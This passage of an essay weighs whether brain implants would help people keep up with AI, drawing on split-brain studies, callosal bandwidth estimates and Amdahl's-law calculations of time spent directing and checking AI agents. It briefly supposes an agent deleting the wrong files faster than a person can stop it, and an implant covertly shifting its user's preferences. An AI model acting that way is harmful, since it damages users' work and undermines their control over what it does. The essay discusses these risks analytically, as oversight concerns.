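There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The four gigabytes measure what a person took in, and specifying the changes in the brain that store it could take far more data. Bostrom also thought it infeasible to download knowledge from one brain to another. His argument, as summarized in the reading-group summary *SRG 4*, is that each brain represents concepts in its own way, without a standard format.

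Research that Xie and Alanwar review gives this argument some support. Among a hundred people, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", and each person assumed that the others shared theirs. Words still work because listeners supply their own meaning, but a device would have to learn how its owner's brain stored the concept of a penguin before it could add a fact about penguins. The task may not be hopeless, because brains also have a lot in common. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which speakers of English, Chinese and French listened to the same story and showed brain activity that fitted a single conceptual space. A device might start from that common structure and adjust to each user.

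In 2019, Gisella Vetere, Paul Frankland and colleagues gave mice a memory of a smell they had never encountered. The researchers stimulated brain cells that respond to that smell while also stimulating a pathway that signals reward or punishment. When the mice later met the real smell, they approached it if it had been paired with reward and avoided it if it had been paired with punishment. But the memory amounted to about one bit, whether the smell was good or bad, and the mice acquired it through repeated pairings, much as they would in ordinary training.

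Jiang distinguishes between speeding up learning and uploading a skill. Stimulation could plausibly speed up learning by giving people richer feedback, correcting their errors sooner and encouraging useful changes in the brain. Uploading would give someone a complete ability with little or no practice, an idea Jiang calls the "input myth". To transfer one pianist's skill to another person, a device would have to allow for the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and way of noticing and correcting wrong notes. Riding a bicycle similarly depends on the rider's body and sense of balance. On this view, a skill consists of a brain, a body and its surroundings working together, and practice coordinates them.

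Jiang deliberately leaves facts and concepts out of this argument. They may be easier to write into the brain than skills, since knowing the date of a treaty doesn't depend on the shape of a person's hands. But someone who learns the date without connecting it to anything else can do little except recite it, and a phone can already supply it. Understanding consists largely of connections, such as what the treaty ended and who resented it, and these depend on what each person already knows. Nobody seems to have shown that a device can supply those connections.

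## Joined brain halves and the case for a link below awareness

The two halves of the brain communicate through the corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million nerve fibres, rather than in sentences. People experience a single visual field even though each half processes only one side of it. Some advocates of merging want to connect an AI system to the brain in the same way. The system would contribute to perception, memory and planning while a thought was still forming, before the serial bottleneck, so a person's slow deliberate choices would not limit what it could add.

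Max Hodak has made this case most boldly. He co-founded Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, which is developing the PRIMA retinal chip. In an interview transcribed as *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), he starts from the puzzle of how billions of scattered neurons produce a unified experience. If scientists solved it, he says, "you could add a third hemisphere" and "redraw the border around the brain". He admits this depends on physics nobody understands yet, but thinks it could well happen within a decade.

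His company is working on hardware for such a link. Inserting electrodes destroys tissue, and Science Corp's *Biohybrid neural interfaces* argues that killing 10,000 cells to record from 1,000 may be justified after a serious injury but is a poor basis for a much larger device. The company instead grows neurons from stem cells inside a device and lets their fibres grow into the brain. A million of these neurons would fit in less than a cubic millimetre and might form over a billion connections. Hodak and his team expect the method to eventually reach "bandwidth on par with the fiber bundle" that joins the brain's halves.

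In *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) makes a related argument from brain anatomy. He points out that long-range fibres fill more than half of the human cerebrum, and infers that a lack of room for wiring held back the evolution of intelligence. Metal wires probably take up less space than nerve fibres, so surgeons could use them to connect electrodes that detect neurons firing in one area to electrodes that excite neurons in a distant area. The brain might learn to use the extra connections.

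### How much the callosum carries

Zheng and Meister's estimate that a neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits per second gives a rough idea of what these links would carry. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*, put the callosum at more than 200 million fibres. If each fibre carries the output of one neuron, and each electrode in a 1,024-channel implant picks up one neuron, then:

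callosum: 200,000,000 × 10 bits/s = 2 gigabits/s

implant: 1,024 × 10 bits/s ≈ 10 kilobits/s

The callosum therefore carries nearly 200,000 times as much as the implant. (The N1's 200 megabits per second are raw voltage samples, which take far more bits to store than the timing of a neuron's spikes.)

Both inputs to the calculation are uncertain. Fabri and Polonara (2023) give a range of 200 to 800 million fibres, which would raise the upper end to 8 gigabits per second. But neighbouring neurons often carry overlapping signals, as the cones of the eye do, so the true total is probably lower.

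Existing devices fall far short of all these figures. The first sensor that Science plans to place on a human brain has 520 recording electrodes, according to The Next Web (2026). Even a million grafted neurons would carry only 10 megabits per second, or half a percent of the callosum's two gigabits. Benson-Tilsen sets a lower target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, guessing that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than ten thousand.

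A more basic difficulty is that the typists, speakers and card memorisers whose results the ceiling is based on presumably all had an intact corpus callosum. The halves of a typist's brain may exchange two gigabits per second, yet she still conveys ten bits per second. A very fast link below awareness can evidently make two systems work as one agent without making that agent fast.

Advocates can reply that the callosum improves a person's choices without increasing their number. In most people, language depends mainly on the left half of the brain, while the right half is often better at spatial patterns, and the link lets both inform the same decision. Similarly, a chess player with an engine connected to her brain might still choose one move at a time but play much better. Throughput would not reflect the improvement, since a brilliant move can carry no more bits than a blunder. However,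 she could get the same move by looking at a screen, so advocates still have to show that a connection inside the brain adds something.

### Two searches at once

Surgeons sometimes cut the callosum in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. Researchers can test how the link affects speed by studying these split-brain patients. When a patient looks at the centre of a screen, each half of the brain receives only the items on the opposite side.

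In 1989, Steven Luck and colleagues had split-brain patients look for a target among other items. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* reports that when the items were divided evenly between left and right, the patients searched twice as fast as people with an intact callosum, as though each half of the brain had its own scanning system.

An invented example shows how this could affect throughput. Suppose that checking an item takes 50 milliseconds, that noticing the display and responding take another 400 milliseconds, and that the target is equally likely to be in any of 16 places. A person who checks all 16 items one at a time needs 1.2 seconds to report four bits, a rate of 3.3 bits per second. Two scanners, each checking half the items at the same time, would need 0.8 seconds, raising the rate to 5 bits per second.

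Luck's result encourages advocates because it suggests that an extra, independent system can speed up a real task. But the patients gained this advantage because surgeons had cut the connection between the halves of their brains. The halves also weren't equally capable. *Guided Visual Search* reported that, in three patients, only the left half could restrict a search to the relevant items, even when the right half searched faster overall. Gazzaniga (1987), in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*, reviewed evidence that the attentional system remains largely integrated after surgeons cut the callosum, even though the two halves then share virtually no perceptual information.

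People with an intact callosum also have some separate memory capacity for each side. *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres* (Brincat and Miller, 2025) reviews experiments in which people remember items more accurately when half appear on the left and half on the right than when all appear on one side. People who have reached the limit for one side can still remember more items on the other. The advantage seems to depend on location, since researchers have not found it consistently for features such as colour or shape.

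This independence ends before the decision. Brincat and Miller describe experiments by John Duncan and colleagues in which monkeys saw a cue, then an object on the left or right, and had to respond only if the object matched the cue. At first, it was mainly prefrontal neurons on the side of the brain opposite the object that distinguished between objects. A few hundred milliseconds later, prefrontal neurons on both sides signalled whether the object was a target. Unlike the earlier signal, this shared one predicted whether the monkey would respond correctly.

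An AI system could therefore help most before the shared signal forms, by holding extra items in memory or searching part of a scene, but its results would still have to feed into a common decision.

### Two decisions at once

In people with an intact brain, choosing one response usually delays the next. If this delay arises because the two choices compete for circuits in the cortex, cutting the corpus callosum should remove it, provided each half of the brain handles one task.

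*Sequential Operation of Disconnected Cerebral Hemispheres in Split-Brain Patients* (Pashler and colleagues, 1994) reports a test of four patients. A light flashed on one side and then another on the other side, and the patient responded to each with the hand on the same side, so each task stayed within one half of the brain. All four patients showed delays very similar to those of other people. Pashler and colleagues concluded that structures beneath the cortex, which the surgeons had left intact, play a critical part in making the choices happen one at a time.

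If they were right, a third hemisphere would have to join the same queue. But the experiment presented the flashes one after the other, and Hazeltine, Weinstein and Ivry (2008), in *Parallel Response Selection after Callosotomy*, suspected that the instructions had led patients to hold back the later response. They presented both signals at once and gave neither task priority. People with an intact callosum still performed clearly worse when doing both tasks, and how much worse depended partly on whether the two hands' responses were compatible. In the split-brain patients, both the drop in performance and the effect of compatibility were much smaller.

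The later experiment is the better test of whether people can choose in parallel, because it removed a reason for waiting. It suggests that one body can support two simple choices at once, which is encouraging for proposals to add a third. It also suggests that the callosum is one source of the interference. A dense link to an AI system might likewise create new conflicts between the actions the machine and the brain were each preparing.

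Separating the brain halves also makes it harder to combine information. In a standard demonstration, researchers show a split-brain patient "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but draws a fire with the left hand. Each half of the brain processes its own word, and the patient never combines them into "hot dog". Someone who wants to merge with an AI needs the two systems to work in parallel and also to combine their results. The patients who gained some ability to work in parallel had lost much of their ability to combine results.

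### One centimetre of callosum

The link needed to combine results may be much smaller than the whole callosum. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients with a fully cut callosum to a man, BT, who still had about a centimetre of his at the back. Standard anatomy assigns that part to vision, so the researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands.

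BT did both. When an experimenter held up fingers on each side, he judged correctly nine times out of ten whether the numbers matched. NR, one of the patients with a complete cut, was correct four times out of ten. When the experimenter touched a finger on one of BT's hands, he could indicate the same finger on the other hand every time. TJ, another patient with a complete cut, located all 26 touches when indicating them on the touched hand, but only 4 out of 30 when indicating them on the opposite hand.

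Brain scans agree with these results. A companion study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that BT's brain activity was still coordinated across the two halves. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, gives the callosum about 250 million fibres. It is very roughly ten centimetres long, so if the fibres were evenly spread, BT would have kept about 25 million, with a capacity of 250 megabits per second. Matching that would take about 24,000 implants with 1,024 channels each, compared with 244,000 for the whole callosum.

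Even less might be enough, because the tests required little information. Judging whether two numbers match takes one bit, and naming one of five objects takes 2.3 bits. A link carrying a few bits per second could pass on the answers, though the tests don't show whether it could also support everyday coordination. Split-brain patients can sometimes pass a few bits between the halves of the brain by cross-cueing, in which one half produces a small movement that the other detects. Michael Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz have proposed cross-cueing to explain reports of patients who seemed to combine information after a complete cut.

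BT is only one person, and each test had few trials. Researchers first assessed him nearly six years after his operation, whereas some earlier patients with a similar remnant had shown gaps in tests within six months of theirs. His brain may have learned over several years to send many kinds of information through the remaining fibres, or he may simply have kept more fibres than those patients did. If the explanation is learning, it helps the advocates' case by showing that an adult brain can find new uses for a narrow link, although those fibres had connected the two halves since childhood.

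### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with their heads joined, are the nearest natural example of a link between two minds. Brain scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex.

There is much weaker evidence about which signals cross the bridge. In a 2011 profile in The New York Times Magazine, Susan Dominus described a test from when the girls were two. Doctors covered one twin's eyes and flashed a light at the other, and electrodes on the first twin's scalp picked up a response from the visual area. They did not publish the results, and a scalp recording cannot show that the first twin saw anything. The family reports far more. They say that each girl can see through the other's eyes, and that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, once tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista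 was eating some. The anatomy makes shared sensations plausible, but these reports come from relatives, not controlled tests.

It is clearer that the twins are two people. Mind Matters (2025) published a book extract that quotes a Canadian television feature in which they describe their disagreements. They tried to pull their heads apart when they were little, and they still fight. Tatiana says of her sister, "She's annoying," and then hugs her.

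Musk hopes that a dense enough connection would keep an AI system from acting independently of the person it was attached to. The Hogan twins are weak evidence against this. Their brains have been linked far below language since before birth, and they still want different things. But their link may carry much less than a corpus callosum does, and nobody has measured its capacity or the twins' throughput.

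### What an AI system would lack

The callosum is also more orderly than a general-purpose data cable. Brincat and Miller write that its fibres mainly connect matching regions on the two sides. *Parallel Wires* reports that in the visual part of the callosum, signals about the left and right of the scene travel in separate streams, so a fibre's position helps preserve where its signal came from. A language model has no visual cortex for those fibres to match, so engineers would have to decide what to connect to what.

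The halves also develop together. People born without a callosum can often recognize with one hand an object they felt with the other, apparently because their brains develop other routes. Adults whose callosum has been cut cannot. Both halves also receive the same hormones, share a body and are affected by the same decisions. An AI system trained elsewhere and attached to a 40-year-old would share none of this history.

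The neurologist Mijail Serruya considers this the central flaw in the investors' case for implants. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, he observes that bonobos and humans have similar eyes, ears and hands but very different brains, and concludes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". He thinks real enhancement would require an additional system that developed alongside the person's brain and was built from the kinds of circuit that evolution has already tested. His comparison is a good reply to the claim that more channels are enough, but it is less effective against Hodak, who also wants to add a new system and not just a faster connection to the old one.

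Hodak responds to the problem of a shared code by arguing that AI systems and brains are already converging on one. He says different models trained on different data develop similar internal representations, which resemble what neuroscientists find in the brain. If so, translation should be easier than it looks, but a device would still have to learn the details of one person's brain. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world*, a proposal whose authors say they are not neuroscientists, suggests that engineers could do this by training an artificial network to predict the person's neural activity, and could then let the network write activity back.

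Benson-Tilsen is more doubtful about computers than about the extra wiring. He argues that programmers don't know which transformations of neural signals would be useful to a mind, whereas neurons already organise themselves around other neurons. He is therefore more hopeful about connecting two people, which he thinks might need about a hundredth as many connections as rewiring one brain. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy* goes further, claiming that people with good enough implants could copy an understanding of mathematics from someone else instead of working through a textbook. A network trained on neural activity might overcome Benson-Tilsen's objection, since no programmer would have to specify the transformations, but learning to predict what a brain will do next may not show what would improve its thinking.

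Electrodes may also be a poor substitute for natural connections. A receiving neuron often sends signals back that adjust the sender, and Benson-Tilsen suspects that learning depends on this. Science's grafted neurons form real synapses, so they may have an advantage. But the company notes that doctors who have transplanted neural tissue into patients often report that it survives and connects, and that "nothing noticeable typically changes with the patient". This is reassuring about safety, but it also shows that new neurons can join a brain without making anyone noticeably more capable, though those grafts were not connected to an AI system.

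### How to tell whether throughput had risen

A linked person who suddenly produced a thousand bits per second would not necessarily have become faster. The AI system might be doing nearly all the work. Mutual information offers a way to separate the two contributions, if experimenters give some information only to the person and some only to the machine:

I(A; P, M) = I(A; M) + I(A; P | M)

A stands for the actions of the linked pair, P for the person's private information and M for the machine's. I(A; M) is how much an observer could predict about the actions from the machine's information alone, and I(A; P | M) is how much the person's information adds. If the total rose from 10 to 1,000 bits per second and the machine's term accounted for 990, the person would still contribute 10.

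The finger test used with BT is a small version of this experiment. If matches and mismatches are equally common and neither number alone hints at the answer, anyone who consistently answers correctly must have combined the two. Researchers could show one number to the person and send the other to the AI system, then increase the pace. They could also borrow from the memory experiments by giving a person as many items as they can hold in memory and sending more through the device. If the person could then use all the items in one judgement without forgetting any of the original ones, the device would have added capacity to their thinking.

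Both experiments would need a comparison in which the same person used the same AI system through a screen and keyboard. Otherwise, a gain from the AI's help could be mistaken for a gain from the brain link. To support the merger argument, people would have to do much better with the link than with the screen and keyboard, on tasks that depended on what they knew or wanted. Nobody appears to have run such a test with an AI system linked below awareness.

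### Whose decision it would be

TJ, the patient who could not match touches across her hands, also tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Her right hand, which the left half of her brain controls, could not arrange four blocks into a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Then she switched to her left hand and made most of the patterns quickly and accurately, so her vision was not the problem. Her explanation was sincere but wrong because the half of her brain that produces speech had no access to the real cause.

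Someone with an AI system connected below awareness could be in a similar position. If the device made one option feel more attractive, the person might choose it and give reasons that had nothing to do with the device. Under Jiang's rule, a decoded thought becomes a message only when the person confirms it. This would offer little protection, because the device would already have influenced what the person wanted to confirm.

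Ordinary decisions also begin outside awareness, as advocates can fairly point out. A chess master feels that a move is right before working out why, and nobody doubts that the move is hers. But her intuition comes from years of her own games, and she can learn from losing that it is unreliable. A company could change an AI system's contribution overnight with a software update, and the person linked to it might notice only that her opinions had shifted.

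Whether the decision was hers would plausibly depend on whether the system responded to her values and whether she could correct it and tell what it had done. The last condition is hard to meet without giving up the advantage of working below awareness. The device could record everything it contributed, but she could read that record at only about 240 words a minute.

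## How much a faster link would help a person directing AI agents

In late 2026, people increasingly hand work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as searching files, running programs and writing reports. The person decides what to ask for, gives the instructions, and reads what comes back. A faster link would mainly speed up giving the instructions, so its value depends on how much of the person's time that step takes.

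Suppose someone spends 60 seconds deciding what to ask, types a 100-word request at 40 words a minute, and reads a 1,000-word answer at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute:

60 s deciding + 150 s typing + 252 s reading = 462 s

An implant that sent the request instantly would cut the exchange to 312 seconds, making it about 1.5 times as fast. But the person could also dictate the request at 150 words a minute, which would take 40 seconds and bring the total to 352 seconds. Compared with dictation, the implant would make the exchange only 1.13 times as fast.

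Ordinary tools can shorten the last stage too. Someone who dictated the request and listened to the answer at 300 words a minute, roughly the speed at which students can still follow a lecture, would finish in 300 seconds, slightly sooner than an implant user who reads at normal speed.

Once an implant is reasonably fast, making it faster saves little time. At five bits a word, the request contains 500 bits. Sending it would take five seconds at 100 bits per second, the first milestone in Musk's forecast, and half a millisecond at a megabit per second. This ten-thousandfold improvement would shorten the exchange from 317 seconds to 312.

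### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967, about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the other parts soon take up most of the time. If a stage takes a share p of the total time, and someone makes that stage s times as fast, then

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the typed exchange, sending the request takes 150/462 of the total time, so p is 0.32. Sending it ten times as fast would make the whole exchange 1.41 times as fast, and sending it instantly would make the exchange 1/(1 − p), or 1.48, times as fast. When the request is dictated, p is only 0.11, and the same two changes would make the exchange 1.11 and 1.13 times as fast.

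By the same formula, a two-way link could make the exchange at most 7.7 times faster, because the person would still spend 60 seconds deciding. Even that gain assumes that the device delivers the answer instantly and the person understands it at once, which no experiment suggests is possible. A tenfold gain would require finishing the whole exchange in 46 seconds, less time than the person spends deciding.

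These figures overstate the implant's benefit in one way, because they treat deciding what to write and typing it as separate steps. Most people work out some of their wording as they type. If 60 of the 150 seconds went to choosing words, instant sending would save only the other 90, and the gain would fall from 1.48 to 1.24.

They also leave out the possibility that people would consult AI systems more often. Someone who could do so without reaching for a phone might ask many small questions that now seem not worth the trouble. This could be valuable even if each exchange took nearly as long as before. Earphones with a microphone offer some of the same convenience, though not in a meeting or on a crowded train.

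### Where a link would matter most

Changing the assumptions shows which people and which tasks have most to gain. The times below are in seconds.

| Exchange | Deciding | Sending | Reading | Total | Gain from instant sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed at 40 words a minute | 60 | 150 | 252 | 462 | 1.48 |
| Typed at 120 words a minute | 60 | 50 | 252 | 362 | 1.16 |
| Dictated | 60 | 40 | 252 | 352 | 1.13 |
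| Dictated after ten minutes' thought | 600 | 40 | 252 | 892 | 1.05 |
| Dictated, with software checking the work | 60 | 40 | 5 | 105 | 1.6 |
| Dictated, with the wording ready and a short reply | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Typed at one word a minute | 60 | 6,000 | 252 | 6,312 | 20 |

The last row describes someone with severe paralysis. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Musk said an implant would have been profound for someone like the physicist Stephen Hawking, and this seems right. In his last years Hawking could write only about one word a minute, so a 100-word request would have taken him an hour and forty minutes. An instant link would have made the whole exchange 20 times as fast. But the speech implant that a man with ALS has used at home, at 56 words a minute, would have made it 15 times as fast.

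A faster link would help a healthy person most when they already had the words ready and the reply was short. This happens, for example, when someone recites an address or retells a story, but it is fairly rare if Zheng and Meister are right about the Musk illusion.

Continuous control, such as steering a vehicle or a robot arm, involves no text. The person repeatedly looks, decides and moves. In the earlier example with a tone and a letter, an implant that removed the movement stage cut each response from 375 milliseconds to 300, making it 1.25 times as fast. A vehicle moving at 30 miles an hour travels about a metre in the 75 milliseconds saved. The practical benefit could be larger than the gain in speed, because corrections based on out-of-date information tend to overshoot. A link could also control all the fingers of a robot hand at once, which is awkward to do with a joystick.

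Engineers can also handle such tasks by building automatic reactions into the machine, so that the person only chooses where it should go, much as Jiang's cube solver relies on practised hands to make the turns. Agents extend this arrangement to other kinds of work, with the person supplying only the goal.

### How much work a short request can start

The usual measure of what agents can do alone is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time people need for software tasks that an AI system completes with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

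Typing the 100-word request takes two and a half minutes. The work would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days, which is almost 650 times as long. An implant that removed the typing would save only the two and a half minutes.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails, by definition, half its attempts at tasks that take people that long, so people can't necessarily forget about it for three days. The scale is also uneven. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

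Everyday work is messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task agents can complete with 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work and 177 times Google's. That puts the two companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, someone who needs dependable results has to check on an agent far more often than the benchmark suggests.

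Many people use the time between visits to run other agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Since the start of 2026, the share of individual users who hand over at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours has risen nearly tenfold. Over a quarter of users save instructions for complex jobs as reusable "skills". Someone who has written 100 words of instructions once can then reuse them with a few words, which removes most of the sending stage without surgery.

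The number of agents a person can keep busy depends on how long each one works alone and how much attention it then needs:

number of agents = 1 + time working alone / attention needed

If each agent works for an hour and then needs one exchange of 462 seconds, a slow typist can supervise nearly nine agents. Dictation raises the number to 11, and instant sending raises it to between 12 and 13. If the agents could work alone for four hours, the typist could supervise 32 without a faster link. Longer jobs usually leave more to check, so the real increase would be smaller, but reducing the supervision agents need still helps far more than speeding it up.

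Spending also suggests that typing doesn't stop people from using more AI. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Matching, steering and checking

People who talk about keeping up with AI may want to produce as much as it does, decide what it does, or make sure it does the work properly. A faster link would help differently with each.

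People can't read as fast as AI writes. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 80 words a second, or 2.3 million words in an eight-hour day. Reading them would take a person about 160 hours, or four working weeks. In *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, Popular AI (2026) explains that this ratio measures how long agents run and does not show that research has become three times as fast. By that measure, agents already put in most of the working hours in OpenAI's research organisation.

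A more realistic aim is to compete with other people who use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment on how much a better model helps. METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure comes from one task in a pilot and could change a good deal, but it is larger than the 1.5 times speed-up that even a perfect output link would give the slow typist.

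Directing AI agents requires very little bandwidth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents carrying out well-defined research tasks while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Telling agents which of 16 research directions to pursue takes four bits, and telling them to pause takes one. An advanced typist conveys four bits in less than half a second, but choosing the direction well may take weeks.

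People also still contribute most through their judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is improving fast, so people may not keep this advantage. If they lose it, they will still have to tell AI systems what they want, but they will have less reason to send them anything else.

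A faster link would help most in an emergency. Suppose an agent runs two commands a second and starts deleting the wrong files. If the person directing it takes five seconds to notice and decide to intervene, ten commands run in that time, and perhaps one more runs while they press a key to stop it. An implant could prevent only that last command, whereas making the agent ask permission before it deletes anything could prevent them all.

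### Checking as the bottleneck

Checking is harder to limit because it grows with the amount of work agents produce. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Researchers do not read 50 times faster, so the share of output that a person reads has almost certainly fallen, though much of it is code and intermediate work that nobody needs to read.

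Scientists outside the AI companies face a similar problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

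Amdahl's law describes these results well. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is an overall speedup of about 1.2 times, even if AI makes some tasks many times faster. The scientists spent most of the saved time on more research, which presumably helped lengthen the queue for experiments.

Much of that queue has nothing to do with human bandwidth. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. Giving a biologist a better connection to a computer would not make cells grow faster. Codreanu said in an interview, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), that the kinds of task AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. A brain link could help with the queue only where scientists are short of time to read and judge results, and only if it helped them understand faster.

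In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics to see what scientists do after AI answers them. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Message logs can't show whether the scientists read the remaining answers carefully, tested them elsewhere or simply trusted them.

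It would be a mistake to trust current agents blindly. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

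These success rates allow a rough comparison between a faster link and a more reliable agent. Suppose a person hands over a three-hour task, spending a minute deciding what to ask and two and a half minutes typing. Checking the result takes half an hour, and if the agent has failed, the person does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of 46%, the expected time is

3.5 + 30 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 131 minutes

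Delegating is therefore about 1.4 times as fast as working alone. An implant that sent the request instantly would reduce the time to 128 minutes, a 2% improvement. Halving the checking time would reduce it to 116 minutes, and raising the success rate to 79% would reduce it to 71. The calculation overstates the time lost to failures, since people can often fix a failed attempt with a hint, but correcting for this would make typing time only slightly more important.

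Evidence from Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that human review must become the limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

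Outsiders can't fully assess this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret that evidence. If METR is right, though, one of the laboratories that uses agents most has not yet run into the limit that critics expect, which weakens the case that slow human checking will soon stop progress. The acceleration doesn't support the argument for implants, because it happened while people were using keyboards and screens.

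### Whether a little more speed is enough

A few bits of information can redirect an enormous amount of work, as the decision to pause a project shows. Advocates of implants therefore have a good answer to the claim that people limited to ten bits per second must lose control of AI. But a keyboard can easily carry those few bits, so this answer favours an implant only if the device would let people give better information, or information they otherwise would not give. For example, a device might detect a designer's reactions to a hundred AI-generated sketches as she glances through them. That would spare her a hundred clicks, and might catch reactions she could not put into words.

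Supporters of a faster link can also say that any gain in speed is welcome, and critics usually give this argument too little credit. Someone who spent eight hours a day in exchanges like the dictated one would save nearly an hour a day with instant sending, and many professionals would pay a lot for that. But the person could save the same 40 seconds per exchange without a faster link by asking for an answer of 840 words instead of 1,000.

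Critics reply that a faster link would not make the human brain any faster. Serruya argues that the brain's pace comes from the timing of signals to the muscles, the rhythm of eye movements and the time neurons take to combine their inputs. He sees these as part of how the whole system computes, not as a few bottlenecks that better hardware could remove. He compares a brain implant to extra USB ports, which do not change a computer's processor.

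The comparison with bonobos shows that bandwidth is not sufficient for human abilities. More bandwidth could still help someone who already has those abilities, and the table gives cases where it would. But agents provide further support for Serruya's main point. People who delegate to agents can now get work done that was beyond them two years ago. Their brains and fingers are no faster, but they have added a different system that does different work.

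### What people lose by delegating

Delegating to AI agents without an implant therefore seems to give a healthy person most of the practical benefit they could expect from merging with AI, at least if the implant would carry only deliberate messages. A link that worked below awareness might add other benefits, but nobody has tested one.

A person who delegates work to an agent understands less of it than if they had done it themselves. If an agent does 27 hours' worth of work and sums it up in 1,000 words, the person can read the summary in about four minutes. Someone who had done the work would also know which approaches failed, which numbers looked odd, and which assumption was made in a hurry. The summary includes these details only if the agent put them in. Codreanu and colleagues mention the worry that AI gives scientists "illusions of understanding", and the scientists in their survey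 reported a shift toward safer questions.

A person who has the final say over AI agents may still have little control if they don't understand what the agents propose. If they approve 99% of proposals, each decision carries at most 0.08 bits on average. If the 1% they reject are no more likely to be bad than the rest, their decisions carry no information about quality. A faster link would let them approve more proposals per hour, but it wouldn't help them recognize the bad ones.

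People can recover some of the understanding in several ways. Software can test code, and a second AI system can look for mistakes in the first one's work, though it may share the same blind spots. People can also study a random sample of the results closely. If one result in twenty has a fault, someone who examines twenty has a 64% chance of finding at least one fault, and learns something about how the agent works even if they find none.

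All of this takes time, but delegating also saves time. In the three-hour task example, an agent with a 79% success rate reduced the expected time to 71 minutes. The person could double the time spent checking to an hour and still expect to finish in 101 minutes.
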